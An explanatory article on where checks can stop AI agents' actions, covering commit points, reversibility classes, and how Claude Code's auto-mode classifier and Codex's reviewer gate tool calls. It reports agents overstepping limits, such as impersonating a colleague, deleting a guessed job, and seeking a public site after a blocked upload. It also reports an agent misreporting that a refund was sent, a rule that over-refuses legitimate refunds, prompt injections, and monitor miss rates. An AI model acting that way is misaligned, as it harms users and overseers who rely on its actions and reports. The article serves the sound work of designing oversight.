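# When to intervene with AI agents: before an action, midway, or after the fact

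## How an AI agent acts and where a check can stop it

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. Unlike a chatbot that only returns text, an agent can also run a shell command, edit a file, change a database record, move money or send an email, so its mistakes can have effects outside the conversation. Its operator has to choose whether to check for mistakes before an action runs, while the model is writing or the task is under way, or after the work is finished. An early check has little evidence to work from, but a later one may come too late to stop a payment.

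For example, a customer tells an online shop that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The shop's AI customer-service agent looks up the order, issues the refund and emails the customer to confirm.

### The agent loop

The model inside this agent only produces text, so it cannot issue a refund itself. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, builds the model's input and executes the actions specified in the model's output. The harness can also block those actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes nearly the same cycle for Claude Code.

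The harness first assembles the context: standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far and the customer's message. The model then generates output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Some tokens are text for the user, which many applications display as it arrives. Others form a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments, such as a refund of 40 dollars on order 5512. The tool call is only text at this stage, and the customer's account doesn't change until the harness passes the request to the payment system. When the result comes back, such as a refund confirmation or an error, the harness appends it to the context and calls the model again. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call. The whole sequence is called a run.

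Runs vary widely in length. In Anthropic's example of repairing a failing test, the agent runs the tests, reads two files, edits one, runs the tests again and reports, in four passes through the model. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before returning control to the user.

A check can sit at four points in this loop. A **pre-action check** happens after the model writes a tool call and before the call runs. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* gives the example of a support agent whose order-cancelling tool pauses the run until a person approves or rejects the call. The harness can store the paused run and resume it later. In Anthropic's version of the loop, if the call is rejected, the model receives a rejection message instead of the tool's result, and it typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

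A **mid-stream stop** acts sooner, cutting the model off while it is still generating text. If the model is partway through writing a tool call, the harness never gets a complete request to execute. A **run interruption** happens between steps, after the harness has the latest result and before it calls the model again. It can pause the agent, redirect it or end the run. The crudest interruptions are caps on the number of tool-use rounds or on spending. Anthropic's development kit offers both, but neither is on by default. **After-the-fact review** inspects a completed action or run and repairs what it can.

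Whether a check can stop an action depends on its position and on whether the agent waits for the verdict. A blocking check makes the action wait, while a parallel check runs as the action proceeds. In OpenAI's toolkit, checks on the user's first message run in parallel by default to save time, and the *Guardrails* documentation warns that the model may already have run tools when the check triggers. A check that appears to come before an action on a diagram can therefore flag a problem too late to prevent it. Checks also differ in what they cover. In the same toolkit, output checks apply only to the final answer, after every tool call in the run has executed. OpenAI advises developers who want every custom tool call checked to put the validation next to the tool that creates the side effect.

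### The commit point and detection delay

A side effect is a change that a tool call makes outside the model, whether in a file, a database, an account, or another person's knowledge. Each side effect has a commit point, after which it exists and cancelling the request can no longer prevent it. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for holding back agents' actions until they pass a check, places the commit point of a file edit at the moment it reaches the real workspace, and that of a message at the moment it is sent. The refund commits when the payment system records it, and the email commits when it leaves the shop. Text that streams to a customer's screen commits almost word by word, because it can't be taken back once the customer has read it.

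The other quantity is detection delay, which is the time, tokens or steps between the start of a fault and the check that flags it. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) defines it as the number of steps from onset to alarm. The onset is the step at which the fault begins, which the monitor isn't given. At every step, the monitor computes a score from what has happened so far, and the alarm is the first step at which the score exceeds a fixed threshold.

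If a fault starts at time *s*, the check flags it after a delay *d*, and the effect commits at time *c*, an intervention can prevent the effect only if *s* + *d* < *c*. Stopping the action also takes time and must finish before *c*. After *c*, the operator can only try to repair the effect.

The same alarm can come before one effect of a run and after another. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows a run that fails at step 20, with the monitor's first alert at step 13. The alert comes seven steps before the failure, but too late to stop anything the agent committed in the first 12 steps.

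*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run from a public collection in which 98 actions made only two changes to the outside world. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Interrupting the agent during the wait would have saved some minutes of computing, but the account would still have been renamed and the message sent to the wrong person.

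A check must run before the commit point, but that is not always enough, because the facts behind an approval can change between the check and the commit. For example, an agent may get permission to deploy a program, spend a few minutes preparing, and deploy it after the owner has withdrawn the permission. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) collected seventeen security advisories, all since fixed, from three agent products. In twelve, the approval did not cover the action the software then executed, and in five, the approval remained in force after the facts it depended on had changed. He proposes checking the permission in the same indivisible operation that makes the effect durable.

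### What a check has to go on

Checking before execution is best for prevention, but waiting provides more evidence. A pre-action check works from a proposal, such as a refund of 40 dollars on order 5512. That proposal looks the same whether a kettle broke in the post, the customer invented the damage, or the agent misread the order number. Later steps add tool results, error messages, contradictions and, finally, the consequences of the action.

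Wang and colleagues traced each of 95 failed runs back to the earliest fault that led to its failure. The median fault entered 18 percent of the way through the run, and the visible symptom appeared a median of 67 percent of the run later. A check triggered by the symptom would therefore usually come after most of the task was done. A check could often come sooner, because in 72 percent of the runs the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, though in most of those cases no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs, and most of them were attempts at benchmark questions, so the exact percentages may not carry over to a shop.

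Strong evidence of failure tends to arrive late. In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) had three language models rate every turn of failed dialogs and agent runs for its relevance to the failure. In customer-support conversations, the closest match to the refund agent, under 5 percent of turns were rated highly relevant, and the first of them came on average 73 percent of the way through. Across all five datasets, the first highly relevant turn came between 59 and 84 percent of the way through. The raters had the whole transcript and knew how it ended, which a live check does not, so these figures probably overstate how early a live check could detect a failure. In *HINTBench*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of not seeing the rest of the run more directly, by cutting recorded runs off just after the first risky action. The best model's F1 score,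 which is out of 100 and falls with both missed risks and false alarms, was 64.43 on the shortened runs and 80.34 on complete ones.

Waiting for evidence helps only if the run lasts long enough to produce it. Dubey compared a monitor that accumulates small anomalies over many steps with one that judges each step separately. The accumulating monitor detected 40 percentage points more of the failures that had nine or more steps left, but only 9 points more of those that had three or fewer. In a separate public collection of 771 failed runs, 61 percent ended within three steps of the failure's onset. Some faults can be detected without accumulating evidence. In Dubey's data, a simple rule that checks whether a tool's result has a shape the tool can return flagged 218 runs, 215 of them within one step of the onset.

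The evidence can also be spread over several steps that each look harmless. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that investigates an outage by reading logs, which happen to contain a secret access key, then summarises them and prepares a message to the on-call channel. Reading logs and notifying the team are both normal, but together they may leak the key. If a check has the same information about a harmful run and a harmless one, it has to give both the same verdict and will be wrong about one of them. In their own test set of 45 risky workflows, checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14 before the commit point. Cordon, which holds outgoing messages in a queue and file changes in a scratch copy until it can examine the whole task, stopped all 45. Delaying the commit point lets Cordon gather more evidence and still intervene in time, but messages go out later.

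### Two ways to be wrong

A check's false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it blocks or flags. Its miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of harmful cases that it lets through.

Suppose the shop's agent proposes 1,000 refunds, of which 980 are proper and 20 are not. A check blocks 49 of the proper ones and 18 of the improper ones. Its false positive rate is 49 out of 980, or 5 percent, and its miss rate is 2 out of 20, or 10 percent. Yet 49 of the 67 refunds it blocked, nearly three quarters, were proper. When harmful actions are rare, most of the actions a check blocks can be harmless even if its false positive rate is low.

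A check's false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured per action or per run. A check that wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless actions will flag at least one action in about 64 percent of harmless runs of twenty actions, if its errors are independent. Dubey counts whole runs. The statistical monitor caught 54 percent of failed runs and raised false alarms on 11 of 63 healthy ones, or 17 percent. On the same runs, a rule that recomputes the agent's stated total from the tool results caught 60 percent of failures with no false alarms, and it raised none on 64 healthy runs collected later. Such a rule works only where the right answer can be computed, as it can for an invoice but rarely can for an apology.

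Lowering an alarm's threshold reduces misses but adds false positives. Waiting for more evidence can reduce both, as long as the action doesn't take effect in the meantime.

### The refund, step by step

Each of the agent's three actions can go wrong. It may look up another customer's order, refund 400 dollars instead of 40, or send the confirmation to the wrong address. The table covers each fault separately, on the assumption that the check recognises it. For the first two columns, we also assume that the check does so before the harness executes the call.

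| Step | Pre-action check | Mid-stream stop | Run interruption after the step | After-the-fact review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | Keeps the other customer's details out of the context | Also prevents the lookup, but a half-written order number offers little to judge | Cannot undo the lookup; can still prevent a refund on the wrong order and a reply that reveals the details | Prevents nothing in this run; can uncover the mix-up |
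| Issue the refund | Prevents the overpayment | Prevents it if the cut comes before the request is complete | Cannot stop the payment; can prevent a second one and an email confirming the wrong sum | Can only try to recover the money |
| Email the customer | Prevents the misdirected email, with the full draft available for inspection | Prevents it if the cut comes before the draft is complete | Cannot recall the email; can prevent any follow-up | Can only send a correction or an apology |

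The lookup changes nothing in the shop's database, but it can still cause harm through later steps. Interrupting the run before those steps can prevent that harm. The refund and the email are harder to undo. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists financial transactions and sent communications as irreversible, though a shop can sometimes recover a payment. A check that runs in parallel with either action may finish too late, after the payment has cleared or the email has gone out.

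A check run after the agent drafts its email, but before the email is sent, can compare the order record, the payment receipt and the draft. It has more information than any earlier check and may well detect that the refund was ten times too large, but the payment system will have recorded the refund one step earlier.

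## Which side effects can be undone

How well an operator can repair a side effect after its commit point depends on the kind of change. If the shop's agent overwrites a delivery address in the order database, the shop can put the old address back. This kind of repair, called restoration, returns the affected state to exactly what it was, usually by rolling back to a saved copy.

If an agent refunds a customer 400 dollars instead of 40, the shop can charge the customer for the difference. This is compensation, a new action that offsets the first without erasing it, and the customer may dispute the charge. A disclosure, such as an email that reveals one customer's order details to another, can't be undone by restoring a saved copy or making a further payment, because neither removes what the second customer has learned.

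### Three conditions for exact restoration

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. A version history or a copy made before the action must contain that state in full. Whoever undoes the change must already have the authority to restore that state without anyone else's help. Nobody outside can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

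An agent may be unable to undo a change even when the earlier state is on record. Suppose it removes a colleague's access to a shared folder, and only an administrator can grant access again. An audit log may list the colleague's exact permissions, but the agent can't restore them.

The information needed for an undo has to be saved before the action runs, because some actions destroy it. *CoAgent* (2026), which describes a system for several agents working on the same data, gives the example of a command that deletes an entire database, which can't be rebuilt unless someone copied it first. Tools in that system therefore have one part that saves what the undo will need, one that performs the action, and one that reverses it. Tools for external emails and payments have no reversing part, because no preparation can make those actions reversible.

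The third condition can fail without the operator noticing. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes an agent that sends a supplier an offer and withdraws it after the supplier has acted on it. The withdrawal cancels the offer but not the supplier's reaction, which the agent's software neither caused nor controls. According to the paper, the only protection is to control who can observe an effect before it is final.

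### The five classes

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes. An action with several effects gets the class of its worst one.

| Class | What is possible afterwards | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing needs undoing | Running a database query that only reads |
| R1, restorable | Exact restoration, because all three conditions hold | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
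| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, knowable cost | Creating a database table, which a later command can delete |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Changing who has access to an account |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing recalls the effect or makes up for it | Emailing confidential details to a customer |

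They suggest that an agent take R0 and R1 actions on its own, get approval or a pre-approved budget for R2, ask every time for R3, and never take R4 actions without explicit authorisation. The classes rank actions by how recoverable they are, not by how much harm they do. A trivial email to a customer is as irreversible as a disastrous one, and a compensable action can still hurt somebody before anyone compensates for it.

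An action doesn't belong in R2 just because it has a cancel or refund command. In an example from Trofimov and Novikov, an agent with a budget of 1,500 euros books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel in parallel to save time. Both bookings succeed, which puts the total 100 euros over budget. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. Compensation can also create a new error. If a payment request times out, the agent may not know whether the payment went through, and a refund issued just in case may return money that nobody paid.

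Other researchers draw the lines elsewhere, and they disagree about email. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) puts sending an email in the same class as deleting data, because the recipients have read it even though the mailbox has only gained a message. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) counts a sent email as compensable, since the sender can follow it with a correction. Either classification can be right, depending on the email. A correction can fix a wrong meeting time if it arrives before the meeting, but it can't undo the disclosure of a home address to a stranger.

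### Why the tool's name is not enough

A tool's class can depend on the arguments it is called with. A file-editing tool only shows the proposed edit in preview mode, but overwrites the file in normal mode. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier therefore starts from the class of a tool's broadest effect and lowers it only when the arguments match a narrowly defined safe form. A database command doesn't qualify just because it begins with SELECT, the usual keyword for reading data, since the query can call a function that changes data. Calls that the classifier doesn't recognise get R4. The classifier returned the expected class in all 738 of their checks, which shows that the software follows its rules. They derived the expected answers from those same rules, so the checks can't show whether the rules are right.

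Whether a message can be undone depends partly on who received it. Microsoft's newer recall feature can remove an email from a colleague's mailbox even after the colleague has opened it, but it doesn't work on messages sent outside the organisation. A recall also removes only the stored copy, so a colleague who has already read a salary figure still knows it and may have passed it on. For the same reason, Waghmare and Sufi class any intended delivery of content to outsiders as R4, even if the sender can delete the message later.

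Whether an action can be undone can depend as much on where it runs as on the arguments passed to the tool. In one experiment, Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that held a half-written, unsaved draft and then reopened them. A draft in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. A draft in a rich-text editor was lost in all three. If the page saved every change to the browser's local storage, the draft came back in all three. The browsers ran under different set-ups, so the differences may not come from the browsers alone. Still, the tool's name doesn't indicate whether closing a tab will lose work.

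In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) describe software that scores how well an action could be undone in its current surroundings. Before each call that would change something, the software searches for a sequence of steps that would undo it, checks those steps against the current state of the database, and scores each from 0 to 1. An exact inverse keeps its full weight, a compensating step loses points for what it leaves behind, and an external side effect scores 0. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, so steps of 0.95, 0.9 and 0 give 0. People assign the weights by hand, and a high score means only that a recovery path appears to exist, because the software doesn't test it.

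A tool's risk also depends on which other tools the agent has. For example, an email search tool becomes a way to leak data if the agent can also read hostile text and send messages out (Model Context Protocol maintainers, 2026).

That standard lets a tool's provider attach four hints: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it reaches outside systems. It has no hint for whether a call can be undone or compensated for. In a census of 98,291 tools on public servers, Trofimov and Novikov found that 26 percent carried no hints. The share rose to 47 percent when they excluded one publisher that supplied nearly half of the tools. An operator therefore has to check each tool to learn what an agent can undo.

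### A registry of 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi did this for 536 tools from 20 servers that use the standard. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 of them and rated all but two, which lacked evidence. The table shows the registry's classes and how many ratings matched them.

| Registry class | Tools in registry | Share | Tools rated in review | Ratings that matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 333 | 62.1% | 34 | 28 |
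| R1 | 31 | 5.8% | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 18 | 3.4% | 16 | 5 |
| R3 | 39 | 7.3% | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 115 | 21.5% | 34 | 30 |
| Total | 536 | 100% | 148 | 75 |

Most of the tools only read. Of the 203 that can change something, 115 (57 percent) are in R4. These classifications are draft judgments made with AI assistance. Each tool is classified by its broadest effect, so many individual calls would rank lower.

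The registry doesn't measure how often agents use each tool. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company's model Claude classified 998,481 tool calls from customers' agents, and only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. This is compatible with the registry's figure because nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, which involves many repeated file edits. Claude had limited information about each customer's system and couldn't tell whether some of the actions were simulated.

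In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) classified 177,436 public tools and used downloads to estimate their use. Tools that act on their environment, rather than read or analyse, rose from 27 to 65 percent of use between November 2024 and February 2026. Most of these tools supported medium-stakes work such as editing files, so irreversible actions didn't necessarily rise as much.

In Sufi's review, 75 of the 148 ratings (51 percent) matched the registry, 67 were higher than the registry's class, and six were lower. The match rate is not a reliable measure of the registry's accuracy. Sufi is a co-author of the registry study, and he approved 139 of the ratings in batches from an AI's proposals. At least one proposal was wrong because it overlooked that a browser search tool can write its results to a file. The sample also included every R1 and R2 tool, and these were the hardest to classify.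 Weighting each class by its share of the registry raises the match rate to about 74 percent. Neither set of labels is known to be correct, so even a perfect match wouldn't have shown that the registry is accurate.

The review shows that the scheme is hard to apply in the middle classes. The ratings matched for 58 of the 68 tools in R0 and R4, but for only 17 of the 80 in the three classes between them. Only one of the 31 tools in R1 stayed there. Many of the differences depended on whether an outsider might observe the change and who would carry out the recovery. For example, changing a shared calendar entry may send an automatic notification to the guests. Waghmare and Sufi ignore such incidental notifications when they assign a class, so a reviewer who counts them will choose a higher one. An operator who lets an agent act alone up to R1 relies on the boundary where the two sets of labels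 differed most.

Using the standard's hints in place of the registry would also change which calls need approval. Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into classes for the 481 tools where they could compare the two, and 118 tools got a different class than in the registry. For 61 of these, the difference changed whether the agent would need a person's approval. Switching to the hints would add that requirement for 41 tools and remove it for 20.

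### Testing the undo

An undo can work as designed and still do damage if someone else has since changed the same thing. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with a text file in which an agent edited one paragraph and a colleague then edited another. Restoring the whole file from a saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the colleague's, in all four versions of the file they tried.

They also tried two more careful methods. One restores the saved copy only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit. Because a colleague had changed it, this method kept the colleague's work but left the agent's mistake for a person to fix. The other is a three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file. It removed the agent's paragraph and kept the colleague's. When both had edited the same line, the merge also left the file unchanged.

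Git, a widely used program for recording versions of files, produced similar conflicts. An agent's commit (a recorded version) is classed as R1 in the registry, and after an ordinary commit the documented undo restored everything the researchers measured. When the agent had committed during a merge of two lines of work, the undo restored the files but lost the markers showing that a merge was in progress. When a colleague had committed after the agent, a command to step back one version removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place.

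In tests on SQLite, a small database engine, an agent created a table, a colleague added a row to it, and the operator deleted the table to undo the agent's action. This also deleted the colleague's row, but the database looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a test that only compared the two states would record a success. Even without a colleague's row, the undo wasn't always exact. If the table numbered its rows automatically, deleting it left behind an empty internal table, so creating a table belongs in R2, not R1.

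Changing existing data was harder to undo. The SQLite tool made each update permanent before it returned a result to the agent, so the database's own rollback command could no longer reverse it. When the researchers had saved the old value beforehand, they could restore it with a conditional update, which ran only if nobody had changed the row since and otherwise left the newer value in place.

These were small tests on made-up data, with two variants of each Git and SQLite scenario, so they don't measure how often recovery fails in practice. The later edits always came before the undo began, so the tests don't cover a colleague who saves a file during the rollback. They do show why detection delay matters even when an action can be undone. The longer a mistake goes unnoticed, the more later work a rollback can destroy.

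### Replaying recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi also estimated what a check based on their classes would have done in 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The runs came from two public benchmarks: AgentDojo, which plants malicious instructions in the material an agent reads, and τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. An attack was present in 949 of the runs, and the other 1,209 were harmless.

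They compared two rules for when to ask a person. A read/write rule requires asking before any call that changes something. Their session guard requires asking before any call in R2 or above, and also tracks what the agent has read. Once the agent has read any data, the guard treats every call that could send data out as R4, unless all the destinations are on an approved list.

The attacker achieved their goal in 47 runs, and the researchers could trace 29 of these attacks to a particular action. The session guard would have requested approval before all 29 actions, and the read/write rule before 18. The difference came entirely from web fetches. When the researchers treated them as ordinary reads, the guard's count also fell to 18. Fetching a web page looks like a read, but the request goes to an outside server and can carry private data in the address.

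Papers disagree on how to class a web fetch. Zhai and colleagues list it among the actions that change nothing. *L3M* (2026), which describes a harness that computes each tool's risk tier from its possible effects, treats a web fetch as irreversible and restricts it to named hosts. Both descriptions can fit, because the request may disclose information even though the returned page changes nothing.

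In the replay, reversibility classes did not also reduce interruptions. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the session guard would have asked for approval 1,904 times and the read/write rule 1,895 times, or about 1.57 times per run for each. Treating web fetches as possible leaks rather than ordinary reads added only 13 of the guard's requests and covered 11 more attack actions. That increase is small for the extra coverage, but the number of requests was already high. Of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent had completed its task, only 119 would have finished without a request under the guard.

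Saving copies of files beforehand hardly reduced how often the agent had to ask the user. A saved copy can lower a private file edit to R1, which the agent can make without asking. Of the 59 calls in the recorded runs that added text to a file, 15 met the conditions for this. Only one of the 15 was in a harmless run, so the copies spared the user one request.

The replay shows where each rule would have paused the agent, but it doesn't show whether the person would have answered correctly or what the agent would have done after a refusal. The perfect score covers only the 29 successful attacks that the researchers could trace to an action and leaves out the other 18.

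Kang and colleagues ran live agents under a stricter rule. Their software refused any change with a reversibility score below 0.80 and did not offer to ask a person. They tested six models on airline, retail and telecom tasks from τ²-bench. Average scores rose in eight of the eighteen combinations of model and task type. On airline tasks, four of the six models gained 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two models that had done best without the rule did worse with it on airline and retail tasks, and one fell from 0.455 to 0.213 on retail. The scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so we can't tell from them whether the refusals were worth it. But a shop's agent that refuses every change it cannot cleanly reverse will also refuse many legitimate requests for refunds and cancellations.

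## Checking an action before it runs

A pre-action check can use a fixed rule, another model or a person to judge the action, and a harness can consult them in turn.

Suppose the shop's agent asks to refund 400 dollars on order 5512 to the card used for the purchase. The harness intercepts the request and checks it against fixed rules, which might allow refunds of up to 50 dollars and deny refunds to any other card. Neither rule covers this request, so the harness passes it to a guard model (a separate model that judges the agent's actions) or to a member of staff. Depending on the verdict, the harness carries out the request, refuses it and gives the agent a reason, or escalates it from the guard model to a person.

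### Fixed rules

Fixed rules are fast and predictable, and the agent can't get past them by arguing. Anthropic points out that the harness enforces these rules in Claude Code, so prompt instructions can influence what the model attempts but not what the harness permits. Securities brokers use the same kind of rule to cap the size of an order before it reaches the exchange.

A permission rule can test only what its pattern can express, such as a command, a file path or a web domain. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares the security rules that developers write for Claude Code in plain language with the controls built into the product. By an automated estimate, the controls covered 16.6 percent of the written rules, and human labels suggested that the true share was lower. For example, "Never commit secrets" has no equivalent control, because no permission pattern inspects the content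 of a commit.

Users also write rules that are too broad. Someone tired of approving test scripts may allow every command that begins with "python", which lets the agent run any Python program. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about half of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026, and many of these rules in effect let the agent run anything.

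### Auto mode's three tiers

Claude Code's auto mode adds a guard model for the calls that the rules don't decide. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described the design in March 2026, and the company made auto mode the default on most plans five months later. Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers.

| Tier | Actions | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading and searching files, and anything the user's own narrow rules allow | Runs without review |
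| 2 | Creating or editing files inside the project folder | Runs without review |
| 3 | Everything else, including most shell commands, web fetches, outside tools and changes to files elsewhere | A guard model reviews the call before it runs |

The tiers roughly follow how easily an action can be undone. When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends any allow rule broad enough to run arbitrary code, because such a rule would let the riskiest commands skip the guard model. Anthropic's current documentation, *permission modes*, lists some exceptions to the tiers. For instance, edits to certain protected files go to the guard model even inside the project, and a user's own "ask" rules still bring up a prompt.

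The guard model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, uses a list of dangerous kinds of action, including deleting cloud storage in bulk, deploying to production, and force-pushing, which overwrites the shared history of a code project. The classifier then checks whether the user authorised the particular action. Serving the user's goal isn't enough to make an action authorised. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job". The agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode is meant to block that kind of guess, since the job could belong to someone else.

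### What the classifier receives

In the March design, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations because they might persuade the classifier that the user had already agreed to an action. It also removes tool results because they can carry prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in a web page or file to hijack a model. If a page contains an instruction to post the company's passwords to an outside address, the classifier never reads the page but can still recognise that the user didn't ask for that. A separate detector scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to anything suspicious.

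Less context also gives the classifier less evidence. If the agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found it in a query result or made it up. When Anthropic tried other combinations, adding the explanations and results made the classifier worse on its test set of overeager actions, while removing the user's messages made it block things the user had plainly requested. The company has since given the classifier selected facts, such as the project's standing instructions and whether a code repository is public. The harness also checks for uncommitted changes before a command that could discard work and passes the result to the classifier.

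### Why the second stage trades one error for another

The classifier runs in two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers yes or no in a single token and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the filter flags an action, the classifier rereads the same input and reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions clear the filter, so the second stage seldom runs, but the filter still adds a short delay to every call it reviews.

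Anthropic measured both versions on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic employees' sessions | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The direction of these changes follows from the design. Auto mode blocks an action only if both stages object to it, so adding the reasoning stage can only lower the false positive rate. But a dangerous action now gets through if the filter passes it, or if the filter flags it and the reasoning stage clears it. With *m₁* for the filter's miss rate and *m₂* for the share of flagged dangerous actions that the reasoning stage clears, the combined miss rate is

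*m* = *m₁* + (1 − *m₁*) × *m₂*

For the overeager actions, 0.17 = 0.066 + 0.934 × *m₂*, so *m₂* is about 0.11. Of the actions the filter had stopped, the reasoning stage therefore released about 11 percent of the dangerous ones and about 95 percent of the harmless ones.

Anthropic's account of the misses suggests why the two go together. In most of the cases its staff examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), the classifier treated this as permission to force-push. Clearing a false alarm often means finding evidence that the user agreed, and a model that looks for such evidence will sometimes accept too little of it. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

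Whether adding the second stage is worthwhile depends on how rare dangerous actions are and how much damage they do. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 reviewed actions are dangerous. At the measured rates, the filter alone would wrongly block about 850 harmless actions, and the two stages together about 40. The second stage would therefore prevent about 800 wrongful blocks but let about one more dangerous action through. That is worthwhile if the action overwrites a backed-up file, but not if it deletes a customer database.

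The 17 percent is also a rough figure. It rests on 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. The rate also depends heavily on the kind of action. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. Of the actions that reached the classifier, it missed 70.3 percent of those that exceeded what the user had authorized and blocked 31.9 percent of those that did not. The tasks were chosen to be ambiguous, so these rates don't contradict Anthropic's, but they show how much the classifier depends on users spelling out what they permit. Both sets of figures date from spring 2026, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier's model and rules.

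OpenAI's Codex has a comparable check, but it doesn't review every action. Most actions run in a sandbox, a restricted environment with limited access to files and the network, and a second agent reviews only requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. In a separate test, the reviewer caught 90.3 percent of synthetic overeager actions. This doesn't show that it is better than Anthropic's classifier, because the two companies used different test cases.

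### After a refusal

A refusal in auto mode doesn't normally end the run. The agent gets a rejection message and an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block, so it usually needs one retry after a wrongful block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user. Anthropic originally had the harness end the process at that point if no user was present. Under the current rules, the blocked action still doesn't run, but the agent keeps working.

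The user can overrule a block, but only by approving the specific action. According to Anthropic, saying "you can force-push" isn't enough, because the user has to name the branch that the push would overwrite. The approval covers only that one action unless the user says otherwise.

In Codex, too, the agent receives the reason for a refusal. In OpenAI's illustration of seven denials, the agent continued by a safer route after four and stopped to ask the user after three.

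Telling the agent to find another way has its own risk. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to permit, notes that agents are designed to look for alternative paths after a denial, and the alternative may be worse. At Anthropic, after an upload to an internal drive failed, an agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode blocked it. The check has to judge each new route separately, which it can do only if every route goes through it.

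A refusal with a reason can also correct ordinary mistakes. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents 580 test scenarios in areas such as customer service, email and finance, with simulated tools. In some of them, the agent fails by cancelling an order before checking that the customer may cancel it, or by leaving out a customer number. The paper then adds three checks before every tool call. One tests the arguments, one looks for required steps the agent skipped, and one looks for irrelevant or repeated calls. If a call fails any check, the agent gets written feedback and can try again up to twice. If it still fails, the harness blocks the call and alerts a person.

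Without the checks, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 failed 151 scenarios and passed 429. With them, it passed 30 of the 151 and failed only two of the 429, so four fifths of the original failures remained. One reason may be that 46 percent of this agent's failures came from a tool call it should have made and didn't. A check that runs at tool calls can catch a skipped step only when the agent proposes a later call. If the agent tells a customer "your refund is on its way" without requesting the refund, and makes no further calls, the check never runs.

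### When a person gives the approval

Until auto mode, Claude Code mainly checked actions by asking the user to approve each command or file change before it ran. Users approve 97 percent of these prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. But users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks.

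The two rates aren't directly comparable, because people may reject a safe plan if they want the work done differently. Still, the gap suggests that people engage more with a plan than with a command. A plan describes what the agent intends to achieve, whereas most approval prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). A reviewer may see hundreds of these prompts in a day.

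When there are too many permission prompts, people stop reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue. Some turn the prompts off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had set the agent to run everything without asking.

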